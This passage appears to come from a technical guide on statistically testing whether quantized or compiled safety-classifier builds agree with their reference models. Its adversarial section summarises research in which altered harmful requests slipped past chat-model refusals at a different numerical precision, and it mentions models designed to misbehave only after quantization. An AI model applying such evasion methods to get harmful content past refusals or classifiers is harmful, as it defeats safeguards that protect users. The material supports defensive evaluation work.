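If none of n test inputs flips, the 95% upper limit on the flip rate is about 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one flip more than 95% of the time. A limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many inputs: 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and 29,956 for 0.01%. The strict FP32 conversions in which Rane saw no flips therefore support a rate below 0.04% for the 7,854 images and below about 0.15% for the 1,938 sentences.

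Even a fairly large test can miss a low flip rate. In *qZACH-ViT*, 240 of 964,920 labels changed, or about one in 4,000. At that rate, a test of 1,000 inputs would find no flips 78% of the time.

When some verdicts do flip, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the upper limit on the flip rate. Suppose 6 of 3,000 harmful inputs are missed-harm flips, an observed rate of 0.2%. The upper limit is the true rate at which a sample this size would have six or fewer flips only 5% of the time, which is about 0.39%. The spreadsheet formula is BETA.INV(0.95, 7, 2994), where 7 is the number of flips plus one and 2,994 is the number of inputs that didn't flip.

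To support a 95% upper limit of 0.1% on the flip rate, a tester needs about 4,700 inputs if one decision flips, 7,800 if three do and 17,000 if ten do. The tester should choose the number of inputs before testing. Adding inputs until the limit looks good enough raises the chance of a wrong conclusion above 5%, unless the method accounts for repeated checks.

The limit applies only to the kind of input the tester counted. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 messages contains about 100 harmful ones. If no decisions flip, the limit is 0.03% for all messages but 3% for missed-harm flips among harmful messages. A team that wants a tight limit on missed harm has to collect harmful inputs separately.

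The formula also assumes independent inputs. If a tester writes 300 prompts and makes ten paraphrases of each, the paraphrases will tend to flip together. In the worst case, the 3,000 prompts carry no more information than 300, and the limit after zero flips is 1% instead of 0.1%. If the team used a test set to choose a quantization recipe, the chosen build did well on that set partly by luck, so the final limit has to come from fresh inputs.

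### Whether the build is worse

The flip rate doesn't show whether the changes make the classifier less accurate. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with an exact one-sided version of McNemar's test (1947), which here compares two models on the same inputs. The tester counts the inputs that only the reference got right (b) and those that only the build got right (c), and ignores the rest. If the two models are equally accurate, each of these b + c inputs is equally likely to fall in either group, so the p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads in b + c fair coin tosses.

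ONNX Runtime's INT8 build of ResNet-50, described earlier, made 114 new errors and corrected 102. In 216 tosses of a fair coin, 114 or more heads come up about 23% of the time. The test therefore gives a p-value of about 0.23 and shows no significant loss of accuracy, even though quantization changed whether the model was right on 216 images.

Comparing the models input by input detects smaller losses than comparing two overall accuracies, because inputs on which the models agree add no noise. For N inputs, the variance of the accuracy difference is approximately

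- 2a(1 − a)/N if the tester treats the results as independent, where a is the accuracy, and
- d/N if the tester pairs them, where d is the share of inputs that change between right and wrong.

If a classifier is 95% accurate and conversion changes whether it is correct on 1% of inputs, the estimated change in accuracy has a variance of about 0.01/N when both versions are tested on the same N inputs. The variance is about 0.095/N when each version is tested on a separate set of N inputs. The unpaired comparison would need more than nine times as many inputs for each model to reach the same precision.

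Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tested this on language models. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,282 questions from five. The table shows some of the results. Its flip rate counts only answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and a negative loss is a gain.

| Build | Flip rate | Accuracy loss (points) | p |
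|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original run again | 1.31% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8B, FP8 | 8.71% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B, FP8 key-value cache | 9.03% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.63% | 1.73 | under 0.00001 |
| 70B, FP8 key-value cache | 4.18% | 0.29 | 0.025 |

Kübler and colleagues also changed the inference software, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU. These harmless changes and the rerun flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of outcomes, and the test flagged none of them. The two FP8 builds of the 8B model have nearly the same flip rate, but only one lost accuracy. The paper concludes that testers should judge a build by the direction of its flips rather than their number. That is right for accuracy, but the number still matters to a team that relies on the reference's other safety tests.

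Kübler and colleagues say their method can detect a loss of 0.3%, but the evidence, in the last row of the table, is fairly weak. They ran three versions of the test and flagged a build if any p-value was below 0.05. Multiplying the p-value of 0.025 by three to allow for this gives 0.075, which is above the threshold, although that correction is somewhat too strict because the three versions overlap.

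A safety team should run the test on harmful and harmless inputs separately. Suppose quantization lowers all scores slightly, so that the build passes 30 harmful messages and 30 harmless ones that the reference flagged. Tested together, these are 30 new errors and 30 corrections, and p is about 0.55. Among the harmful messages alone, there are 30 new errors and no corrections, which would happen by chance about once in a billion times.

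The test also needs at least five flips to reach significance, even if they all go in the same direction. Four missed-harm flips with no newly caught harm give p = 0.06.

Reviewers need to label only the flips, because the test ignores inputs on which the models agree. A team can run both models on 300,000 unlabelled messages and, if 0.3% flip, send about 900 to reviewers. The reviewers' labels give the net number of new errors per 300,000 messages. To express that number as a share of harmful messages, the team must also estimate how many of the 300,000 are harmful.

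### Whether it is no worse than a stated limit

A nonsignificant result can mean that the models are equally good or that the test was too small to detect a difference. Suppose that, on 200 harmful messages, a build misses 4 that the reference caught and catches 1 that the reference missed. McNemar's test gives p = 0.19, but the observed loss is 1.5 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a loss of more than 3 points.

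In a non-inferiority test, the team first chooses the largest loss it would accept, usually called the non-inferiority margin. This section calls it the *allowed loss*, because "margin" already means a score's distance from the threshold. The build passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that value. An equivalence test also limits improvement, so it would fail a build that is much better than the reference.

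For the ResNet-50 build, Rane's 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.51 points to a gain of 0.22. The build is non-inferior if the allowed loss is 1 point but narrowly fails if it is 0.5 points, even though McNemar's test found no significant loss in the same data. Conversely, in *NOLLI* (2026), which compares language models on English and Korean puzzles, McNemar's test found a difference for four models, but all four were well within the study's limit of 10 points.

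Drug regulators have long experience with this kind of test. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires researchers to fix the allowed loss in advance. They can't choose a value just because a trial of feasible size can meet it, or plan for a larger loss because they expect the new drug to have other advantages. The equivalent for a classifier would be to tolerate more missed harm because the build is twice as fast. The team may accept that trade, but it should do so openly after seeing the loss.

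The guideline also warns that an insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are. A safety test has this problem if all its harmful messages are blatant, because both models will flag them and the build will pass even if its decisions on harder cases have changed.

A good allowed loss has a reason behind it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests basing it on something concrete, such as a known noise floor, instead of a round number. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) sets the limit at 3 points, which is less than the 5.2 points the next larger model gains. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends a smaller allowed loss where a wrong action is much worse than a human review, which is often true of missed harm.

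Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of inputs:

n = 6.18 × d / m²,

where d is again the share of inputs that change between right and wrong, and m is the allowed loss. The factor 6.18 gives a build that is truly as good as the reference an 80% chance of passing, while a build whose loss equals m passes 5% of the time. For missed harm, all n inputs must be harmful:

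| Allowed loss (points) | Inputs if 1% of outcomes change | Inputs if 4% change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 620 | 2,500 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 9,900 |
| 0.25 | 9,900 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 62,000 | 250,000 |

Halving the allowed loss quadruples the number of inputs needed. The number also quadruples if the true loss is half the allowed amount rather than zero, because the gap between the true loss and the limit is then half as large. Singh applies the formula to equivalence tests, but there it gives a build with no true difference only about a 60% chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% takes nearly 40% more inputs.

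The formula is unreliable when it predicts only a few flips. The Clopper–Pearson limit still works then, because the net loss in recall can't exceed the rate of missed-harm flips. In the example with 6 flips in 3,000, that rate is at most about 0.39%, so the build meets an allowed loss of 0.5 points even if it catches no harmful inputs that the original missed.

Published evaluations of compressed language models rarely meet this standard. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Among 309 comparisons published by one vendor, 17% were large enough to show equivalence within 2 points, and 6% showed a significant difference. The other 77% or so were too small to show equivalence and showed no significant difference. Singh also checked 16 published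 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found no allowed loss stated in advance for any of them.

### Testing the surroundings of one input

ProCerDCL, the method that Li and colleagues used to study two Torch-TensorRT faults, asks how often the reference and the build disagree in the neighbourhood of a single input. It takes one image, adds random noise up to a set strength and runs both models on the result. It repeats this with fresh noise, and each noisy copy counts as one draw. There are three possible answers:

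- **Accept:** the disagreement rate is at or below the limit.
- **Reject:** the rate is above the limit by more than a set gap.
- **Inconclusive:** the draws don't support either claim.

The test is sequential, so it updates its confidence limits as the draws come in and stops as soon as it can accept or reject. If it reaches a maximum number of draws first, it returns "inconclusive". An ordinary 95% limit would be too optimistic, because a tester who keeps checking it has many chances to stop when the results happen to look good. ProCerDCL therefore uses wider limits that stay valid however often they are checked. In 5,000 simulated runs with a true rate above the range where it should abstain, it never wrongly accepted.

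Li and colleagues tested 20 images for each of 21 image-classification tasks with two compilers, TensorRT and PyTorch's TorchInductor. Of the 840 checks at a limit of 0.1%, 817 ended in acceptance, 19 were inconclusive and 4 ended in rejection. The median check took 13,312 draws, each of which required running both models. At the same 99% confidence, a single look after 4,603 draws without a disagreement would have been enough, so a test that allows early stopping can take more draws. Early stopping saves the most draws when the build is bad. For example, the interpolation fault described earlier led to rejection after about 1,000 draws.

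To see what testing neighbourhoods adds to an ordinary test, Li and colleagues damaged a compiled ResNet-18 by changing the weights of one layer. They then compared testing on 1,000 unmodified images with testing on the neighbourhoods of 30 images. In this experiment, they counted a disagreement only if the reference model kept its original label and the compiled model didn't.

| Size of the change | Labels changed on 1,000 clean images | Accepted | Inconclusive | Rejected |
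|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 | 9 | 5 | 16 |
| 120% | 18 | 7 | 0 | 23 |

The clean test barely detected the 20% fault, while ProCerDCL rejected the build on more than half of the images. Noise probably helps because it moves some copies closer to a decision boundary, where a small error can change the label. The comparison somewhat favors ProCerDCL, which runs the models on thousands of noisy copies of each image. For the interpolation fault, Li and colleagues calculate that 1,000 ordinary images would have revealed at least one changed label 99% of the time.

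Even the largest fault passed on 7 of the 30 images, so the result depends on which images the tester picks. An acceptance also doesn't show how often decisions flip on real traffic, which doesn't consist of noisy copies of one picture. But the same sequential test works with any source of independent draws. A team could draw messages at random from stored traffic and stop once the test has shown that the flip rate is low enough.

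The result holds only for the batch size tested. When Li and colleagues ran noisy copies one at a time instead of in batches of 256, 4 of 25,088 decisions changed for one TensorRT build. That is 0.016%, which is negligible if the limit is 0.1% but not if it is 0.01%.

### Many languages and harm categories

A service that covers ten languages and eight categories of harm has 80 combinations. Showing that the missed-harm flip rate is below 0.1% in each one takes 2,995 harmful inputs per combination, or about 240,000 in total, and only if none of them flips. Even a very good build, with a true flip rate of 0.02%, would produce about 48 flips on average, so it would almost certainly fail in at least one combination.

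A looser limit for each combination is more realistic. With 1,000 inputs and a limit of 1%, up to four flips are acceptable, because the upper confidence bound for 4 in 1,000 is 0.91%. The same build would then almost certainly pass for all 80 combinations, though the test would require 80,000 inputs. The team can still set a stricter limit for each language or for harmful traffic as a whole.

Whether the team has to correct for running 80 tests depends on the claim:

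- **The build passes only if every combination passes.** No correction is necessary. If the rate in one language is above the limit, that language passes its own test at most 5% of the time, so the whole build passes at most 5% of the time.
- **The team publishes a separate limit for each combination.** On average, up to 4 of the 80 limits will be wrong. To keep the chance of any error at 5%, the team can divide 5% by 80 and use 0.0625% for each. Supporting a rate below 0.1% then takes 7,375 inputs without a flip instead of 2,995.
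- **The team looks for losses with 80 McNemar tests.** Even if the build is as good as the reference, about four tests could come out significant by chance. The same correction prevents this but makes real losses harder to detect.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a test's conclusion. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, one shift toward harmful replies had p = 0.047 before correction and 0.14 after.

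Combining all categories into one test avoids the correction but can hide a loss in one of them. In Kübler and colleagues' results, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights lost 577 answers and gained 549 across six benchmarks (p = 0.21). On one of them, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA, it lost 17 and gained only 4 (p = 0.004, or about 0.02 after correction for six benchmarks). Kübler and colleagues therefore also use a test based on the benchmark with the most significant drop. In their simulations, this test worked best when only one benchmark was affected, and the combined test worked best when all of them were.

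### Why a borderline probe set does not give a traffic rate

Inputs that are unlikely to flip contribute little to McNemar's test, so testers can save time by leaving them out. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times with some randomness and dropped questions whose score never changed. This cut one benchmark from 12,032 questions to 6,807 and kept 86% to 89% of the flips in two quantized versions.

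Leaving stable inputs out of the test set raises the measured flip rate, and using a probe set of borderline inputs raises it further. The Clopper–Pearson limit calculated from those probes is valid for borderline inputs but does not directly bound the flip rate on traffic.

*Stratification* lets the tester use both kinds of input. The tester divides traffic into groups (strata), tests a random sample from each and weights each group's flip rate by its share of traffic. LiteRT's ResNet-50 build shows why the weights matter. It flipped 25.5% of Rane's borderline probes, but these were the lowest-margin tenth of their pool, so they account for only 0.1 × 25.5% = 2.55 points of the pool's flip rate. That is close to the 2.42% measured on the evaluation images, which suggests that nearly all the flips were in that tenth.

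Here is an invented example for a safety classifier, with 1,000 messages from each group:

| Reference score | Share of traffic | Flips in 1,000 | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the threshold | 3% | 100 | 0.30% |
| Further away | 7% | 5 | 0.035% |
| Clear | 90% | 0 | 0% |

The estimated flip rate is 0.335%. A simple random sample of 3,000 messages would contain only about 10 flips, and its estimate would have a standard error about three times as large.

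*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) favors the inputs within each group that are more likely to be errors, then gives them less weight in the estimate to correct for their over-representation. With 100 labels from a set of handwritten digits, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimated error rate to about a ninth of what random sampling gave, but the gains were much smaller on other datasets. In one case, choosing inputs by suspected errors without grouping them was slightly worse than random sampling, because the scores used to choose them predicted errors poorly. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a similar method for very rare failures and includes some ordinary inputs so that no single input gets an extreme weight.

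The clear messages need the most care, because even a small flip rate among them affects many users. In the example, zero flips in 1,000 only shows that their flip rate is below 0.3%. Since they make up 90% of traffic, their flips could add as much as 0.27 points to the estimate, almost doubling it. Running 10,000 clear messages without a flip would reduce that maximum to 0.03 points, and nobody would have to label them.

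## Adversarial inputs and automated search for disagreements

A flip rate measured on ordinary traffic may not hold for *adversarial inputs*, which are pieces of harmful content that someone has deliberately altered until a classifier passes them, for example by misspelling words or adding faint noise to a picture. A random sample of traffic may contain very few of these inputs, so a team has to test them separately.

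### Why altered inputs are more exposed to conversion

Someone who alters a message to evade a classifier often stops as soon as it gets through. The message's score is then just below the threshold, where a small conversion error can change the decision.

In the earlier example, conversion errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 logit flipped 0.4% of ordinary messages. Suppose a sender alters a message until its logit falls below the threshold, and each alteration lowers the logit by 0.5. The final logit is then between 0 and 0.5 below the threshold. If every value in that range is equally likely, the same conversion errors flip about 8% of such messages. If each alteration lowers the logit by 0.05, they flip about 40%. Text changes by whole characters or words, so its score probably moves in larger steps than the score of an image altered with faint noise. Conversion errors may therefore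 flip a smaller share of altered texts than of altered images.

These flips can make the converted build safer or less safe, depending on which version the sender worked against. If the sender worked against the reference model, perhaps because its developers published it, the reference passes the message, and a flip means the build catches it. If the sender instead worked against a build copied from a phone, the build passes the message, and a flip means only the reference would have caught it. The build can also pass attempts that the reference narrowly caught.

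Rounding inside the network can also erase or enlarge an alteration. Suppose a layer rounds its values to whole numbers. An alteration that raises a value from 0.1 to 0.3 disappears, because both round to 0. If it raises a value from 0.4 to 0.6, the difference grows from 0.2 to 1, because 0.4 rounds to 0 and 0.6 rounds to 1.

### Quantization is not a defence

Early work suggested that coarse rounding might protect a model from adversarial attacks. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) reported that networks restricted to the values −1 and 1 resisted some attacks better than full-precision networks and did no worse against others.

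Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found that quantizing an image classifier from full precision to 5 bits lowered its accuracy on ordinary images only from 94.8% to 94.7%, but lowered its accuracy on adversarially altered images from 39.3% to 30.2%. A team that tested only ordinary images would have missed the larger drop and approved the 5-bit model.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the disturbance. In the first layer, 3-bit rounding reduced the effect of alterations of up to about 3 brightness levels out of 255 but magnified larger ones. Each layer can amplify a disturbance, so even a faint alteration may be large by the time it reaches the later layers. When they trained the network to limit this amplification, the 5-bit version did slightly better than the full-precision version on altered images (51.8% versus 49.1%). This suggests that the loss comes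 from the amplification, and that rounding alone doesn't make it inevitable.

Some apparent gains in robustness came from weak tests. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, tested image classifiers quantized to 1 to 4 bits. A 2-bit network kept 83% accuracy in one test but only 6% in another, while the full-precision network scored 0% and 3%. The first test relied on how the network's output responds to tiny changes in the input. Rounding hides many of these responses, which made the test weak. This effect, called *gradient masking*, makes a model look more robust than it is.

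Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found the same problem in networks with 1-bit weights. One such network had 27% accuracy on adversarially altered images, compared with 0% for its full-precision counterpart. Repeating the attack from 20 random starting points reduced the 27% to 18%. Gupta and Ajanthan then corrected the attack without changing the network's predictions, and it succeeded almost every time against quantized networks. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that gradient masking can give the same false sense of security about language models on phones and other small devices.

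Even a real gain in robustness may apply to only one kind of alteration. According to *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), low-bit image classifiers resisted faint changes to individual pixels better than full-precision ones, but their accuracy fell faster as those changes grew stronger. The low-bit classifiers had no significant advantage against altered patches.

*AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) provides the most useful recent comparison for an INT8 build. It quantized two networks that classify brain signals and altered their inputs within fixed limits. One network's accuracy on ordinary signals was 57.4% in both FP32 and simulated INT8. On altered signals, its accuracy was 22.8% in FP32 and 22.6% in INT8, so quantization neither protected the network nor noticeably weakened it.

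They also measured how well alterations made for one version worked on the other:

transfer efficiency = (A_clean − A_transfer) / (A_clean − A_direct).

Here A_clean is a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, A_direct its accuracy on inputs altered against that same model, and A_transfer its accuracy on inputs altered against the other version. A value of 1 means that inputs altered against the other version reduce the model's accuracy as much as inputs altered against the model itself. For the INT8 network, the value was (57.42 − 22.78) / (57.42 − 22.57) = 0.994. In the other direction, it was 0.997.

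Bernhard and colleagues had found that alterations often failed to transfer between versions, except when the alterations pushed inputs further past the decision boundary. The two results are compatible because they trained each low-bit network separately, so the versions differed in their weights as well as their numerical precision. An INT8 build made by post-training quantization is much closer to its reference, so most inputs that clearly evade one should also evade the other.

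Rehman and Shafique then ran the quantized networks with TensorRT on an NVIDIA Jetson board. For one network, the predictions matched the INT8 simulation on 97.4% of ordinary signals and 97.8% of altered ones. For the other, they matched on about 95% of both. Altered inputs were therefore no more likely to cause disagreement here. This may be because the test kept altering each input for a fixed number of steps, which probably moved many of them well past the decision boundary. The agreement figures compare two INT8 versions, so they don't show how often TensorRT's predictions differed from those of the FP32 model.

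### How the search tools work

The converter-testing tools described earlier generate new models or apply different optimizations. The next three tools keep the two versions of a model fixed and search for an input on which they disagree.

| Tool | What it changes | What guides the search | What counts as a find |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFuzz (2018) | Adds random noise to an image, up to a limit for each pixel | Whether the image produces unfamiliar activity inside the 32-bit network | Different labels from the two versions |
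| DiffChaser (2019) | Adds random noise to an image, also with a limit | How far apart the two versions' outputs are, or how close the two leading classes are | The first pair of different labels for an image |
| DiverGet (2022) | Applies realistic faults, such as missing lines, noise and rotation | How far apart the two versions' probabilities or internal activity are | Every pair of different labels, if the image passes a quality check |

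Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, adapted a method that programmers use to find bugs, called coverage-guided fuzzing. The tool starts with a collection of ordinary images and repeats four steps:

1. It picks an image from the collection, favouring recent additions.
2. It adds random noise to make new versions of the image.
3. It runs both networks on the new versions and saves any on which their labels differ.
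4. It compares the activity inside the 32-bit network with the activity recorded for earlier images. If the nearest match is far enough away, the new image joins the collection.

The fourth step lets the search build on partial progress. Even if a changed image hasn't caused a disagreement, it may have put the network into an unfamiliar state, and changing the image again can then cause one.

Odena and Goodfellow trained a handwritten-digit classifier using 32-bit numbers, then truncated its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images, but the search found disagreements near about 70% of the images it started from. Random search with the same number of changes found none.

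The 70% figure is imprecise, because the paper doesn't give the number of starting images. Its graph shows ten runs. If those were all the runs, 7 successes in 10 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The search could also change each pixel by up to 0.4, which is large if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Still, the result clearly shows that finding zero flips on 10,000 ordinary images is little evidence of how often flips occur on images that someone has changed on purpose.

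*DiverGet* (Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2022) describes DiffChaser as using a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising altered images, combines them and changes them again. Once DiffChaser finds a disagreement for an image, it stops or starts over, so it can show that a disagreement exists but not how many others there are.

DiverGet looks for as many disagreements as possible among distortions that could happen naturally. Haj Yahmed and colleagues applied it to aerial images that record a hundred or more wavelengths of light. It starts only from images that the original model classified correctly. Each candidate in the search is a list of instructions, such as "rotate by this angle" or "drop this line". DiverGet applies the instructions to an image, compares how the two versions of the model classify it, and uses the results to choose the next candidates. It discards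 any image whose signal-to-noise ratio is below 20 decibels, the point at which the typical error is a tenth of the largest possible value.

The test covered two networks and two landscapes, with 8-bit builds from TensorFlow Lite. DiverGet and DiffChaser each made 250 altered versions of every image patch. DiverGet found at least one disagreement for 41% of patches with its better search algorithm and 27% with the other, while DiffChaser found one for 11%. Part of the difference arises because DiverGet could rotate an image or remove lines from it, while DiffChaser could only add noise, so the comparison doesn't show that DiverGet searches more efficiently. DiffChaser was also faster at finding a first disagreement on one of the two networks.

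### Which inputs disagree, and whether retraining helps

Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, studied disagreements without searching for inputs that cause them. They converted eight networks with TensorFlow Lite and Core ML, then compared each converted version with its original on ordinary data and on 42 datasets that differed from the training data. Some of these datasets contained blurred or noisy pictures, and others came from new cameras or websites.

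In 82% of the comparisons, the build disagreed with the original more often on the changed data. One 8-bit digit classifier disagreed on 14 of 10,000 ordinary images and on 542 after simulated fog, although its accuracy under fog changed by only 0.78 points. A team therefore can't assume that a build that agrees well on clean data will do so on poor-quality data. Distortion didn't always increase disagreement, though. For one photograph classifier, disagreements fell from 514 on ordinary images to 51 on blurred ones.

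As in Rane's tests, most disagreements had small margins, and the margin usually predicted them better than three other measures of uncertainty. But Hu and colleagues also found 238 disagreements in which the leading class was ahead by more than 0.95, all from TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit builds. A probe set of borderline inputs would miss these, which is a reason to test altered inputs with large margins too.

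Hu and colleagues then added the disagreements to the training data, retrained the original models and converted them again. For a wildlife classifier, 24 of 469 disagreements remained, but 438 new ones appeared. For a photograph classifier, 47 of 540 remained and 354 new ones appeared. Retraining moves the decision boundary, so different inputs end up next to it. A team that retrains on the disagreements it has found and then tests only those inputs will greatly overestimate the improvement.

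Hu and colleagues found that quantization-aware training generally led to fewer disagreements, while Haj Yahmed and colleagues found more than with post-training quantization. However, the two studies compared different pairs of models. Hu and colleagues trained a model with simulated rounding and compared it with its own quantized version. Haj Yahmed and colleagues compared the quantized version with the original model from before the training, so their count includes the effects of retraining. If the developers evaluated the original model, Haj Yahmed and colleagues' comparison is the relevant one.

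### What a successful search shows

A converted model can disagree with its original on inputs close to ones where the two agree, and TensorFuzz and DiverGet found many such disagreements. Finding one is a weak reason by itself to reject a build, because almost any change to the arithmetic will move the decision boundary somewhere.

How common disagreements are near an ordinary input depends on how far the input moves. Disagreements seem to be rare under random noise in sound builds. TensorFuzz's random search found none, and most of the neighbourhoods that Li and colleagues tested with ProCerDCL met a 0.1% limit on disagreements.

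Larger distortions cause disagreements more often. In the DiverGet study, randomly chosen distortions caused disagreements in 0.02% to 1.07% of attempts, but only 3% to 4% of the distorted images passed the quality check. Dividing the median disagreement rate by the median pass rate suggests that roughly 1% to 29% of the acceptable images caused a disagreement. The same correction reduces guided search's advantage over random choice from at least twentyfold to between 1.1 and 8 times. Much of DiverGet's success therefore came from producing images that passed the check.

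An adversary can also find disagreements that random testing misses. The strongest evidence for this comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, who tested whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Their tool, PrecisionDiff, looked for altered requests that a model refused in BF16 but appeared to answer in FP16. The table shows how often each kind of search succeeded for 50 requests:

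| Search | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2% | 0% |
| General-purpose fuzzing | 8% | 0% |
| PrecisionDiff | 72% | 68% |

Both formats use 16 bits, so an adversary may not need aggressive quantization. As a control, two copies of a model at the same precision gave identical outputs. The percentages count requests for which the search succeeded at least once, so they aren't flip rates for traffic. The study also judged each reply by its opening words, so some replies that seemed to comply may have contained nothing harmful. For 4-bit quantization, *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports that an altered input can widen the gap in harmful compliance between the quantized and original versions of a chat model from 8.2 to 13.6 points. The paper calls this effect modest, and it was measured in one model family without confidence intervals.

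None of these studies tested a text safety classifier. The search tools worked on images, and the text models that Hu and colleagues tested judged film reviews. Those models had few disagreements. For example, one changed its verdict on 8 of 5,000 ordinary reviews after 16-bit conversion. Chat models are closer in design to generative guard models, but their refusals don't measure a classifier's verdicts. A text classifier presumably also has disagreements that someone could find, but these studies don't provide a basis for estimating how many.

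### Using a robustness test set to compare builds

A team can check for this problem without building a search tool. Many developers already have a robustness test set from the original evaluation, with misspelled, reworded or translated harmful messages, or cropped or blurred pictures. The team runs the same files through the reference model and through the converted build on the deployment hardware, then compares the two verdicts for each file.

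The set should also contain harmless inputs with the same kinds of alteration. Otherwise a build that flags every misspelled message would look excellent. Here is an invented result for 1,000 inputs of each kind:

| Inputs | Flagged by the reference | Of these, passed by the build | Passed by the reference | Of these, flagged by the build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered harmful | 700 | 14 | 300 | 30 |
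| Altered harmless | 60 | 9 | 940 | 12 |

The build has 14 missed-harm flips, or 2% of the 700 harmful inputs that the reference caught. Comparing totals would hide these flips and suggest that conversion made the classifier more robust, because the build catches 716 harmful inputs overall. The 95% upper limit on the missed-harm flip rate is about 3.1%, or higher if many of the inputs are variants of the same few messages. The 12 false-alarm flips need their own limit, because catching more harmful inputs doesn't undo the harm of blocking harmless ones.

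The 30 newly caught inputs are weaker evidence of an improvement than they seem. If the developers collected the harmful inputs by trying to evade the reference, many of the 300 that it passed will be just below its threshold, and almost any change in the arithmetic will push some of them above it. The build looks better on these inputs because they were chosen to evade the reference. An adversary who worked against the build would find other inputs that evade it.

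The team should record which version of the classifier each altered input was made for. If it has people who test the classifier by trying to evade it, they should repeat that work on the converted build with the same time and resources. The old test set shows only whether the build still catches what the reference caught, so new attempts are needed to measure how well the build resists attacks designed against it.

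As with borderline probes, flip rates from either set don't apply to ordinary traffic. They are more useful for comparing two candidate builds or finding types of alteration that cause flips. If 11 of the 14 missed-harm flips involve unusual spacing, for example, the team should check the tokenizer before blaming quantization. It should also run the inputs that flipped on every later build, along with new inputs that nobody has used for tuning or retraining.

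Comparing builds matters even more when the model comes from an outside supplier. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) describes how someone can design a model to misbehave only after quantization. Compilation could in principle be misused in the same way. The team therefore has to evaluate the deployed build itself.

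## Proving that two versions agree

A search tool that finds no disagreement between two versions of a classifier may have missed one. Formal verification can rule out disagreements. A verifier takes both networks and a region of inputs, such as every picture within 3 brightness levels of a given photograph, and tries to prove that the networks agree everywhere in that region. So far, this works only for networks much smaller than most safety classifiers. The proof also applies to a mathematical description of the networks, which can differ from the program that runs on the device.

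### Three properties to prove

| Property | What must hold for every input in the region |
|---|---|
| ε-equivalence | The outputs of the two networks differ by less than ε. |
| Top-1 equivalence | Both networks give their highest score to the same class. |
| δ-Top-1 equivalence | Both networks give their highest score to the same class whenever the reference assigns a class a probability of at least δ. |

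For a service that compares one logit with a threshold, ε-equivalence is the most useful of the three. If ε is 0.1, every input in the region whose logit is at least 0.1 from the threshold keeps its verdict. This holds for any threshold, so the operator can change it later without a new proof. With several classes, the top class must lead by at least 2ε to keep the verdict. For a generative guard model, it is better to directly bound the error in the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits.

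With two classes, Top-1 equivalence only means that the two versions agree at a threshold of 0.5. An engineer who uses a threshold of 0.9 can subtract 2.2, the logit of 0.9, from each network's output, which moves the decision boundary to 0.

Top-1 equivalence is usually false for a region that crosses the threshold, because some inputs there score so close to the threshold that a tiny error flips the decision. A realistic proof therefore has to leave out inputs with small margins, so δ-Top-1 equivalence covers only inputs on which the reference is confident.

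### A worked example

Suppose the reference computes ReLU(0.83x − 0.41y), where x and y lie between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0. Quantization rounds the weights, so the build computes ReLU(0.8x − 0.4y).

One way to compare the two networks is to find each one's output range and subtract. The reference's output lies in [0, 0.83] and the build's in [0, 0.80], so the build minus the reference lies in [−0.83, 0.80]. This bound is correct but useless, because it includes cases where the two networks receive different inputs.

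A *differential* verifier directly tracks the difference between the build and the reference. Before the ReLU, the build minus the reference is −0.03x + 0.01y, which lies in [−0.03, 0.01]. A ReLU never enlarges the difference between two numbers or reverses its sign, so the outputs also differ by an amount in [−0.03, 0.01]. Any input whose margin exceeds 0.03 therefore gets the same verdict from both. With a threshold of 0.5, only inputs that the reference scores from 0.49 up to 0.53 could get different verdicts.

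Even this range is slightly too wide. The build's value before the ReLU is higher than the original's only when y is more than three times x, but then both values are negative and both outputs are 0. The true range is [−0.03, 0], so false-alarm flips are impossible here. A verifier's bound covers every error that can occur, but it may also include errors that never occur.

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the calculation at each layer. If a weight is w in the reference and w′ in the build, then

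new difference = w′ × (old difference) + (w′ − w) × (reference's value).

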